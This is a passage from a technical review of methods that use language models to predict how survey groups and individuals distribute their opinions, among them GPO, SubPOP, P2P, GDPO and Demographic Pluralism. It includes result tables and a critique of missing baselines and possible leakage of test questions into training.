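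Another experiment treated each person as a group. From each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys, Zhao and colleagues picked 100 respondents at random and took their answers to 30 questions. Twelve of each person's answers served as examples and the other 18 as targets. The module trained on 40% of the people and predicted the answers of the other 60%, about 900 people. Because each person chooses only one option per question, a method's accuracy was how often the person chose the option it scored highest. GPO was more accurate than the other methods across the 15 topics. Training a separate model for each person took so much computation that Zhao and colleagues tested per-person fine-tuning and reward models only on the survey about guns.

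All the texts were in English, even for countries such as Egypt, China and Japan. Zhao and colleagues warn that the language of the questions could considerably affect the results. They also didn't measure whether fitting a system to a group's opinions makes it less helpful or more harmful.

### Ablations

An ablation changes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. The table shows two ablations of GPO with Alpaca-7B embeddings.

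| Dataset and version | 40% of groups | 60% of groups | 80% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, GPO | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, standard transformer | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| OpinionQA, GPO | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| OpinionQA, GPO with group descriptions | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.926 |

In the original paper, the caption for the comparison with a standard transformer names both datasets, but the scores must come from GlobalOpinionQA. GPO scores 0.799 in this comparison, whereas it scores 0.946 on OpinionQA with the same embeddings and 80% of the groups.

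The standard transformer read the tuples in order, used positional encodings and predicted the targets one after another. It still received each text and its value as a single token. GPO beat it by 0.018 to 0.038, which supports making the predictions independent of tuple order. The experiment changed the mask, the encodings and the prediction method together, so it can't show which mattered most.

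The choice of embedding had a larger effect, although this was measured on the other dataset, OpinionQA. Trained on 80% of the groups, GPO scored 0.946 when it averaged the embeddings of all the tokens and 0.903 when it used only the last token's embedding. Joining the two embeddings gave 0.942, and the difference between this and 0.946 is within the variation between seeds.

Adding a description of the group to every token lowered the score in all three splits, though the drop of 0.010 in the 60% split is smaller than the variation between seeds. Zhao and colleagues explain that the module, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge about groups. It is trained on at most 18 descriptions, which is very few for learning what a phrase such as "lives in the Northeast" implies about opinions. The descriptions may even worsen predictions for new groups by letting the module identify each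 training group and memorise its answers. They suggest replacing the untrained transformer with a pretrained language model, which might provide the missing knowledge.

They also report that performance improved with more training groups. The OpinionQA scores in the table fit this, but the GlobalOpinionQA scores don't, since training on 80% of the countries gave almost the same result as training on 40%. The splits also differ in which groups remain for testing, so the rise on OpinionQA may partly reflect easier test groups.

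### The missing comparison with an average

Zhao and colleagues build each group's data from the full set of survey questions, and the training groups answered the same questions as the test groups. Neither the paper nor the instructions for their released code mention any questions held back from training. Unless the training script holds some back, the module has already been trained on the target questions, with the answers of up to 18 other US groups, even when the test group is new to it.

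The module could then predict well by memorising the average answer to each question, without inferring anything about the new group. For 500 questions with four options each, it would need to store 2,000 numbers, and it has about a million weights.

An obvious baseline, missing from the seven tested, would ignore the examples and predict each test group's shares as the average of the training groups' shares on the same question. If this average did as well as GPO, the examples, the embeddings and the transformer would all be unnecessary for these questions. A question that nobody has answered yet has no such average, but these experiments don't show how well GPO would predict the answers to one.

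On their project page, Zhao and colleagues argue that GPO does more than reproduce the overall preferences in the dataset. Their evidence is an OpinionQA question on how worried people are about climate change, with 15 example questions for each group. They print the observed and predicted shares for six groups, so the missing comparison can be calculated for this question. In the table, each group's average is the mean of the other five groups' observed shares.

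| Group | "Very worried", observed | "Very worried", GPO | Alignment score, GPO | Alignment score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4% | 44.7% | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Less than high school | 39.9% | 37.8% | 0.979 | 0.902 |
| Hindu | 65.5% | 77.1% | 0.948 | 0.902 |
| Jewish | 48.0% | 26.2% | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Liberal | 68.6% | 50.3% | 0.868 | 0.872 |
| Asian | 55.4% | 52.3% | 0.958 | 0.979 |
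| Mean | 53.8% | 48.1% | 0.927 | 0.916 |

GPO is better for three groups and the simple average is better for the other three. The group prompts do much worse, with mean scores of 0.814 for Alpaca-7B and 0.793 for Llama2-13B-chat. The simple average achieves about 90% of GPO's improvement over the prompted Alpaca-7B.

The most surprising forecast is for liberals. GPO predicts that 50.3% are very worried about climate change, almost the same as the 50.8% average of the other five groups, but the true figure is 68.6%. Concern about climate change is closely tied to political ideology in the United States, so 15 answers from liberals should usually be enough to predict an above-average level of worry.

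GPO distinguishes between the six groups to some extent. Its predictions for "very worried" correlate at about 0.7 with the observed shares, and it correctly puts Hindus well above people who didn't finish high school. But this is one question, chosen as an illustration, and the six groups may not resemble the ones GPO trained on. The calculation shows that an average can be hard to beat on a question like this, but not which method is better overall.

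GPO's predicted share of 77.1% for Hindus also rules out the double softmax described in the softmax section, which would cap every share on a four-option question at 48%. The lowest share GPO predicted for this group was 4.1%, so the highest and lowest scores must have differed by about 2.9. The module therefore output scores on a wider scale, not shares.

The other experiments provide indirect evidence. GPO's predictions for Nigeria improved with more examples, which wouldn't happen if the module ignored them. But the graph doesn't include the average of the other countries, so we can't tell how many examples GPO needs to beat that average, or whether it ever does. GPO also beat in-context fine-tuning, which was trained on the same groups. This could be because GPO infers a group's opinions better, or because it memorises the other groups' answers better.

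An average is probably a weaker baseline for countries than for US groups, because countries differ more. For US groups, a stronger baseline would be to find the training group whose answers to the example questions are most similar to the test group's, and copy its answers to the target questions. With "Republican" as the test group, this baseline might select "Conservative".

The test on individuals needs a similar baseline, which would predict for everybody the most popular answer among the training respondents. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracy of random guessing instead. On the question about education spending from the section on softmax, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but always predicting "a top priority" would be right 54% of the time.

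### Tests on individual chat users

Chat users write their own prompts, so a predictor usually can't average other people's answers to the same question. Ryan and colleagues tested GPO in this setting as part of their work on SynthesizeMe, a method in which a language model writes a description of a user from their past choices. They used the adaptation from the previous section, which predicts which of two responses a user would prefer.

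Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, draws on two public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, people compare responses from two anonymous models, and in PRISM, people from many countries rate responses in conversations that often concern values or controversial topics. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalisation. They then discarded comparisons on which five language-model judges mostly agreed. This left 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. GPO was trained on 23 of the Arena users and tested on 89; for PRISM, it was trained on 280 users and tested on 378.

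In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPO again on the same benchmark. Their method writes out a user's likely preferences and a set of weighted criteria before scoring responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method predicted correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, both in this test and in the 2025 test by Ryan and colleagues. Guessing would get 50%.

| Method | Arena, 2025 | PRISM, 2025 | Arena, 2026 | PRISM, 2026 |
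|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Language model as judge, with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 | 55.2 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Reward model without personalisation | 68.3 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | | | 72.7 | 65.3 |

Variational preference learning infers a hidden list of numbers for each user, and PAL represents each user as a mixture of typical users. Both did about as well as GPO. Larger language models helped GPO only slightly. With embeddings from a 70-billion-parameter model, GPO's accuracy was 58.1% on Arena and 55.7% on PRISM in the 2025 test, and 58.5% on Arena and 59.2% on PRISM in the 2026 test.

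The reward model without personalisation is the closest equivalent to the missing average. It learns only what people in the dataset tend to prefer, yet it beat GPO by 6 to 12 percentage points.

This comparison is unfair to GPO, however, because the reward model had much more training data. It doesn't need several past choices from each user, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 training examples from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The 23 Arena users available to GPO made roughly 235 comparisons in total. The result shows that somebody with plenty of data on general preferences would have predicted these users' choices better with an ordinary reward model than with GPO, but it doesn't show which method would predict better with equal data.

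GPO's modest accuracy on new prompts may mean that familiar questions helped it in the survey experiments, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A single person's choice is harder to predict than the average of a large group, the two long responses may differ in many ways at once, and GPO had few users to learn from, especially on Arena. Testing GPO on survey data with both new groups and new questions would isolate the effect of question familiarity.

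A third test found higher accuracy for GPO, but it doesn't measure how well GPO learns from examples. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions that people had posted online. In each pair, a language model wrote one response to meet the criteria that mattered to the person asking and the other to avoid meeting them. The benchmark contains only one question per person, so GPO had no earlier choices by that person to use as context and had to predict the better response from the question and the two responses alone.

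With Llama 3.1 8B, GPO chose correctly 58.8% of the time for arts and entertainment, 66.5% for lifestyle and 67.6% for society and culture. Some of this accuracy may come from general differences between the responses. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier that used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of". It was right 61% to 65% of the time, but unlike GPO, it had trained on responses from the benchmark.

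Ma and colleagues also gave GPO a description of each user, which improved its accuracy in five of six comparisons across two language models. The largest gain was from 63.0% to 67.7%. This is consistent with the ablation in which group descriptions made GPO worse, because GPO already had the group's answers to other questions in that ablation. In this experiment, the description was its only information about the user.

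## Experiments with other ways of fitting opinion distributions

GPO needs some answers from the group whose opinions it predicts and many more from other groups. Some other methods use only answers from the target population, some learn from large surveys and then need only the group's name, and some use no opinion data at all. These differences matter because a forecast is most useful where nobody has run a survey.

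### Answers from the target group

A language model's estimates of the share of a group that would choose each answer may be systematically wrong, for example by being too extreme. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrects such errors with a regression, without changing the language model. Suppose a model estimates that 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% of people would choose the four answers to a question about trust in doctors, and the true shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each answer gives one training pair of an estimated share and a true share, such as 60% and 25%. From many pairs, the regression learns which true share tends to go with each estimate. It then converts the estimates for new questions one answer at a time and rescales them to total 100% for each question.

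They tested this on 15 language models and 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey of attitudes to science and health. They fitted a separate regression for each combination of dataset, model, prompt type and readout method. The correction raised the alignment score on held-out questions in 94.8% of these settings, and the average change was 16.3 percentage points. One to ten observed distributions were usually enough to train it.

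The gain was larger when the original estimates were worse. For the five main models, the average score rose from 80.1% to 85.1% when the models stated percentages directly, and from 64.0% to 84.6% when the researchers built each distribution from five sampled answers. Five samples can only give shares in steps of 20%, so any smoothing would help.

Some of the correction may just be smoothing. On the World Values Survey questions, nine of the fifteen corrected scores for prompts that named no group are exactly 80.3%, although they come from four models and three readout methods. A regression whose output didn't depend on its input would produce this pattern, because it would give every option the same number, and rescaling would turn those numbers into equal shares. The main results don't include a score for a uniform guess, so they don't show whether it would also be 80.3%.

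The correction also made predictions worse for some groups, because it used the same regression for all of them. With stated percentages, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, but the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6% to 82.6%.

Jo compared a still simpler correction, a single temperature, with fine-tuning Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small open model. The task was to predict answers to OpinionQA questions. Jo trained the model with cross-entropy on 70% of the 1,506 questions and kept 15% for the final test.

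| Version | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model, unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last row uses each question's true answers to choose the best temperature, so it isn't a forecast. The single temperature achieves more than half of fine-tuning's improvement without changing the order of any options, so much of the original model's error was misplaced confidence. The rest of the improvement must come from learning something about the answers themselves.

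In another experiment, Jo fine-tuned the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. It improved on the original model in nearly every combination. The gains were largest when the model was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on technology companies and tested on everyday technology such as online dating. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. However, Jo compared it with the original model at its usual temperature, so part of each gain may come from reduced overconfidence, which would help on any topic.

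Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, also leave the language model unchanged, but they combine the answers of many imaginary respondents. Their method, P2P, has a language model write up to 300 profiles that differ in attributes such as ideology and values. It favours the kinds of profile that produce varied answers. Each profile answers every question with one option, and a regression then gives the profiles weights. The predicted share for option $k$ of question $i$ is

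$$\sum_j w_j\, d_{j,ik},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of profile $j$, and $d_{j,ik}$ is 1 if that profile chose the option and 0 otherwise. The regression looks for weights that reproduce the observed shares on the training questions. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero, so a small set of profiles remains.

On held-out questions from 14 Pew polls, the mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per option. Profiles drawn from US census data had an error of 0.029 after the same weighting. On the poll about trust in science, the typical error was about 9 points with fitted weights and 18 points when every profile counted equally.

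A profile's weight doesn't have to match the proportion of real people who resemble it. In a test on Hong Kong, for example, profiles written for the United States and weighted to fit Hong Kong's answers had a lower average error than profiles written for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong profiles did better more often on questions where American and Hong Kong opinion differed most. P2P therefore suits a survey with a few missing questions. Wang and colleagues designed it to predict new questions within one survey, and don't claim that the weights carry over to another.

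### From shares to written text

Survey answers are single letters, whereas people mostly use language models to write. Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which Yao and colleagues developed, divides writing into two steps. The model first draws a belief, such as "the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change", and then writes a response that expresses it. For a prompt $x$, a belief $b$ and a response $y$,

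$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid b, x).$$

If 8% of a group hold a belief, the model should draw that belief 8% of the time. Its responses then express the belief in the same proportion, provided each response matches the belief drawn for it.

The training loss has one term for each step. The belief term is

$$\ell_{\text{belief}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_0 \mid x),\, P^*\big) - \ln p_\theta(b \mid x).$$

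Each belief consists of a single-token label, $b_0$, followed by a description in words. The first part of the loss compares the model's distribution over labels with the group's observed distribution $P^*$. The second part trains the model to produce the whole belief, including the description.

The response term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{response}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \ln p_\theta(y \mid x, b_c) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, b_c).$$

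Here $y_c$ is a response that expresses the belief $b_c$, $y_r$ is one that doesn't, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The function $g(y)$ is positive if this stage has made the response $y$ more probable, so the loss falls as $y_c$ gains probability relative to $y_r$.

Without $b_c$, this is ordinary DPO, and people with opposite views give the model conflicting preferences. A supporter of EU climate policy prefers praise of it to criticism and an opponent prefers the reverse, so training favours whichever comparison is more common. Adding the belief $b_c$ removes the conflict, because the model can learn to write praise after a favourable belief and criticism after an unfavourable one.

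Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with a separate model for each of three countries. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions and wrote a response for each possible answer. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between each country's survey shares and the beliefs produced by Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary training on the preferred responses.

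| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO nearly triples the distance from the target distribution that remains after supervised fine-tuning, while GDPO reduces it by a third or more. When Yao and colleagues trained with each GDPO term separately, the belief term closed most of the gap and the response term closed little of it. The paper describes splitting the data by dialogue rather than by question, so the test dialogues may contain reworded questions from the training data.

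The second step worked less well. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of Pythia's responses contained the chosen belief, compared with 39% to 47% for DPO. A model can therefore choose beliefs in nearly the right proportions but express them in different proportions when it writes. The experiment didn't measure the distribution of views in the texts.

In one example, the survey question was how well the European Union was responding to climate change. "Somewhat good job" had 56% support and "very bad job" had 8%. GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, expressed the 56% view after supervised fine-tuning, but after GDPO it wrote that the EU's policies had been "a complete failure". This shows that the model can produce a minority view. A single response can't show whether it does so 8% of the time, because a model that always condemned the EU could have given the same response.

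GDPO also gave the closest match on real film reviews from Amazon, where the belief was a rating from one to five and the response was a review. Ratings suit the method because every reviewer states one, but most preference data contains no explicit beliefs. Yao and colleagues suggest using software to infer them from the text. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, object that GDPO relies heavily on dividing the beliefs or groups correctly. The labels for the opinion questions represent degrees of agreement, which fits a scale from "very good" to "very bad" better than a choice between political parties.

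Predicting answers is harder when there is no list of beliefs to choose from. Jo tested this with questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show that asks 100 people for short answers. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. An answer can contain several tokens, so its probability is a product, such as

$$p(\text{umbrella}) = p(\text{um}) \times p(\text{brella} \mid \text{um}).$$

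Jo applied cross-entropy at each token, with extra weight on the first because it determines which answers remain possible. An evaluation program generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and matched the groups to the survey answers. After training, the mean total variation distance on unseen questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the share of questions for which the model produced no answer matching the survey fell from about 30% to 20%. Jo trained on only 10% of the 8,714 questions because of limited computing power, so more data might improve these results.

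The training also had side effects. The model trained on *Family Feud* cut off about one in three short stories and left the punchlines out of its jokes, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. Its accuracy rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the model trained on OpinionQA became less accurate on most of the topics that Jo reports. A system that only forecasts surveys doesn't need to write stories or jokes, but a chatbot trained this way would be worse at some of its other tasks.

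### Answers from other surveys

With enough survey data, a language model can learn to predict a group's answers from its name alone. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose. It has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 examples, each pairing a group with its distribution of answers to a question. The training set has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew polls that aren't in OpinionQA, with the answers of 22 US groups. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and are used only for testing.

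The prompt states one fact about the group, for instance that the respondent lives in the South, and then asks the question. The model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and so on are the prediction. The loss is the forward KL divergence from the observed shares $P_i$ to the predicted shares $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{p_i}.$$

This loss equals cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the observed shares, so the two losses have the same gradient. It weights each option by its observed share. If people choose an option but the model gives it almost no probability, $\ln(P_i/p_i)$ becomes very large, and the model can reduce it only by giving that option more probability.

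Reverse KL, which swaps $P$ and $p$, weights each option by its predicted share instead. An option that the model ignores then contributes almost nothing. The KL penalty in RLHF has this form, because it averages over the policy's own responses. The two divergences can disagree about which of two imperfect predictions is better. Suppose a group divides 90% to 10%:

| Prediction | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
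|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.168 | 0.227 |

Forward KL gives the second prediction a lower loss, even though it is wrong by 25 percentage points and the first by only 10, because it penalises erasing a minority more than exaggerating one. Suh and colleagues also tried Wasserstein distance as the loss and got similar distances on validation questions. They preferred KL because it doesn't require ordered options.

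The table gives the mean Wasserstein distances for four language models. A uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, while sampling variation between human respondents gives about 0.03 on each.

| Test and method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, prompt only | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
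| General Social Survey, prompt only | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Without training, the smallest model was hardly better than a uniform guess. Showing the models how a group's answers were distributed on five similar questions gave distances of 0.166 to 0.186 on OpinionQA, so few-shot prompting failed here as it had in the GPO experiments. Fine-tuning cut the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt.

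Both tests use new questions, so the model can't succeed by memorising how other groups answered them. Suh and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions in SubPOP and OpinionQA to find any with the same meaning. The gains varied by topic. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on the poll about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on the one about guns. Several of the training polls covered science or the pandemic, but none was mainly about guns.

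The model also improved for groups whose names weren't in the training data. Suh and colleagues found that training closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompted Llama-2-7B and human sampling variation for the 22 training groups, and 43% for the new ones. The figure for age groups was 45%, although SubPOP's training data has no age labels. The lowest was 28%, for people in the racial category "other". Only the labels of these groups are new, because their members also belong to the training groups.

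A model could score well by predicting typical American opinion for every group. To test for this, Suh and colleagues gave the trained model one group's name and compared its prediction with another group's answers. For education, the distance between prediction and answers grew as the two groups' education levels got further apart, as does the distance between the groups' real answers. A model that was only prompted showed no such pattern, so training had taught the model to use the group's name.

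They also compared three kinds of training target, using Llama-2-7B:

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 individual answers in the observed proportions | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 individual answers in the observed proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on only the most popular answer loses most of the benefit, because it teaches the model to give one option all the probability. Training on individual answers works almost as well as training on the full shares, as cross-entropy theory predicts, but using 100 answers per question requires 100 times as many training examples. Using 50 answers also rounds each share to the nearest 2%.

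Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would reach a distance of 0.07 with 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions if the number of groups stayed the same. Pew runs around 20 of these polls a year, with about 60 usable questions each, so asking that many would take about 65 years.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same training method for countries. They trained seven language models on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey, then tested them on new countries, new questions and both together. The new countries formed two test sets, one of African countries and one of countries with medium GDP. The score below is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon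 divergence, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New countries, familiar questions | 0.881 and 0.890 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.777 |
| New countries, new questions | 0.783 and 0.784 |

This model was much worse at predicting answers to new questions than answers from new countries. This matters for judging GPO, because its survey experiments tested new groups on questions that other groups had apparently already answered. The paper describes the pattern as general, and its other Llama model and two Vicuna models show it, but three Qwen models predicted new countries' answers about equally well on new and familiar questions.

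Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.613 before training and 0.823 after, but the trained model still averaged 0.786 with the wrong country. About four fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the country named. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, and its predictions varied less between countries than real answers do. They advise caution about using language models to simulate surveys, even after this kind of training.

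P2P came close to the score of Cao and colleagues' model with much less data. Wang and colleagues fitted P2P separately to the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong, using fewer than 190 training entries for each, and it scored 0.71 to 0.75 on the political questions. Cao and colleagues' model was trained on about 8,400 entries and scored 0.78.

### No opinion data

For a country without relevant surveys, a method has to rely on what language models already contain. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a general language model works with several smaller ones, each trained on texts from a particular community or perspective. To predict a distribution, the system combines the community models' probabilities for the next token, according to *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025). It doesn't need survey answers, but it needs texts that represent each community, which may be hard to collect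 at scale.

In tests by Suh and colleagues, Modular Pluralism had a distance of 0.285 on OpinionQA, much worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. It was better than a prompted model at naming the most popular answer, with an error rate of 56% compared with 73%. In the version tested, the general model picked the one comment from the community models that best fitted the group and used it to answer. This discards the variety that the community models provide, which may explain the poor distance.

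Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, replace the community models with prompts about demographic groups. For each question and country, their method works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which attributes are relevant. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The program forms every combination of these attributes, such as Catholic women over 65, and a language model removes implausible ones.
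3. For each group, a language model writes a typical person and then several different perspectives that such people might have on the question.
4. A language model answers the question from each perspective, which gives a distribution over the options.
5. The program averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

Public statistics usually give the size of each category but not of each combination. The method therefore estimates a group's share of the population by multiplying the shares of its categories. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 30% has a degree, it assumes that 6% is over 65 and has a degree, even if few older people went to university.

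Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, and separately on VITAL, a subset about health and the environment. They used four open language models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method's Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's. On the full dataset, it ranged from 0.267 to 0.287, compared with 0.329 to 0.355 for Modular Pluralism.

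Generating several perspectives was the most important step on the full dataset. Wu and colleagues also checked the predictions for individual demographic groups, using respondents' original survey answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance for these groups fell from 0.381 with one perspective to 0.267 with several, so the improvement at the national level did not come only from errors in different groups cancelling out.

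Weighting every group equally worked better than weighting groups by population in seven of eight comparisons. This is odd, because the correct way to combine groups is to weight them by population. For example, if 80% of a group that makes up 90% of the population supports a policy, and 20% of everyone else does, national support is 74%, but equal weights give 50%.

Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate for larger groups, particularly in poorer countries. Population weights therefore put the most emphasis on the worst predictions. They don't know why larger groups had larger errors, and they don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. The population weights are also only estimates, calculated on the assumption that attributes such as age and education are independent.

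The effect was small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.275 with population weights and 0.268 with equal weights. A third scheme weights each group by 1 minus its population share, so smaller groups get more weight. It did almost exactly as well as equal weights, but the two schemes are nearly identical when there are many groups. With 20 groups, one with 1% of the population gets a weight of 5.2% and one with 20% gets 4.2%.

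To compare the method with ones that learn from survey answers, Wu and colleagues trained the rivals on 730 questions and tested all of them on 1,191 others. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances, so lower is better:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
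| Fine-tuning as in Cao and colleagues | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism beat the fine-tuned models in three of four cases without using any survey answers. It also beat P2P with all four models in the 19 countries where both methods could run, though the scores were close with Qwen3-14B (0.279 to 0.290).

The result for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B is suspicious. Its distance of 0.539 is far worse than the 0.394 for the same model with only a prompt, so training on real answers apparently made it worse at predicting them. One possible cause is that Wu and colleagues obtained distributions from the models' token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. This raises every ratio between shares to the tenth power, so a correct prediction of 60% and 40% would become 98% and 2%.

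Demographic Pluralism is less affected by this because it averages many predictions. If 60% of the perspectives lean one way and 40% the other, the average is still close to 60–40 even when each prediction is nearly certain. A method that makes one prediction per country doesn't benefit from this averaging. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B still did well, so the temperature can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the comparison at a temperature of 1 would show how much of Demographic Pluralism's advantage comes from the demographic groups and how much from averaging.

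### Data needs and tests compared

GPO and SubPOP can't be ranked fairly by their published scores, because no experiment here has given both methods the same data and test. GPO's best alignment score on OpinionQA was 0.946. If SubPOP's distances are normalised, as their size suggests, subtracting them from 1 gives 0.894 to 0.906 on the same dataset. But the SubPOP models had the harder task of predicting answers to new questions from a group's name, while GPO had 15 answers from each test group and had apparently trained on other groups' answers to the same questions.

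| Method | Opinion data it needs | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | Other groups' answers, and some from the target group | New groups |
| Supervised correction | One to ten observed distributions, or more | New questions, same groups |
| Fine-tuning by Jo | The target population's answers to about 1,000 questions | New questions, same population |
| P2P | The target population's answers to part of a survey | New questions, usually in the same survey |
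| GDPO | The target group's answers, with texts that express them | New dialogues, same group |
| SubPOP fine-tuning | 22 groups' answers to 3,229 questions | New questions, surveys and group names |
| Fine-tuning by Cao and colleagues | 46 countries' answers to 150 questions | New countries and questions |
| Modular Pluralism | None, but it needs texts from each community | Survey questions |
| Demographic Pluralism | None, but it needs population statistics | Survey questions in 131 countries |

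## Experiments that train one model on the predictions of many groups

The methods so far predict how groups answer. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, at the University of California, Irvine, use such predictions as rewards for training a language model. They first developed a way to train the GPO module when groups don't want to share their data.

### Training the predictor without collecting the data

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues train the module by federated averaging. Each group trains its own copy of the network and shares only the network's weights. A round has three steps:

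1. A server sends the current module to every training group.
2. Each group trains its copy for six local epochs, drawing new context and target questions each time.
3. The groups return their weights $\theta_g$, and the server averages them.

The average is

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \sum_g p_g\,\theta_g, \qquad p_g = \frac{|D_g|}{\sum_{g'} |D_{g'}|},$$

where $|D_g|$ is the number of preference tuples that group $g$ has. A country's influence therefore depends on how many questions pollsters asked there, not on its population. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, used five countries from GlobalOpinionQA, with 712 questions for Japan and 309 for China. If these five trained together and their questions had similar numbers of options, Japan would get 28% of the weight and China 12%.

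Averaging networks can fail when groups have opposing preferences. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that, with balanced preference groups, a single model trained this way did no better than random guessing until participants adapted it to their own data. The GPO module is less prone to this problem because it adapts to each group from examples without changing its weights.

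The test used published national percentages and mostly the same setup as the GPO experiments, including the same countries, with 60% of them used for training, and Alpaca-7B embeddings. It shows that the module can learn without a central dataset, but not that the method protects privacy. Srewa and colleagues mention that an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from shared weights.

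The PluralLLM paper reports that its federated method converged 46% faster than centralised training, after 634 communication rounds instead of 1,180 epochs. But each country gets six turns at training in a federated round and only one in a centralised epoch. By round 634 each country had had 3,804 turns, 3.2 times as many as in the centralised run, so the federated method needed more computation. It could still finish sooner if the countries trained at the same time, because it would then take only as long as 3,804 turns. Centralised training runs through about eight countries one after another, for a total of about 9,440 turns.

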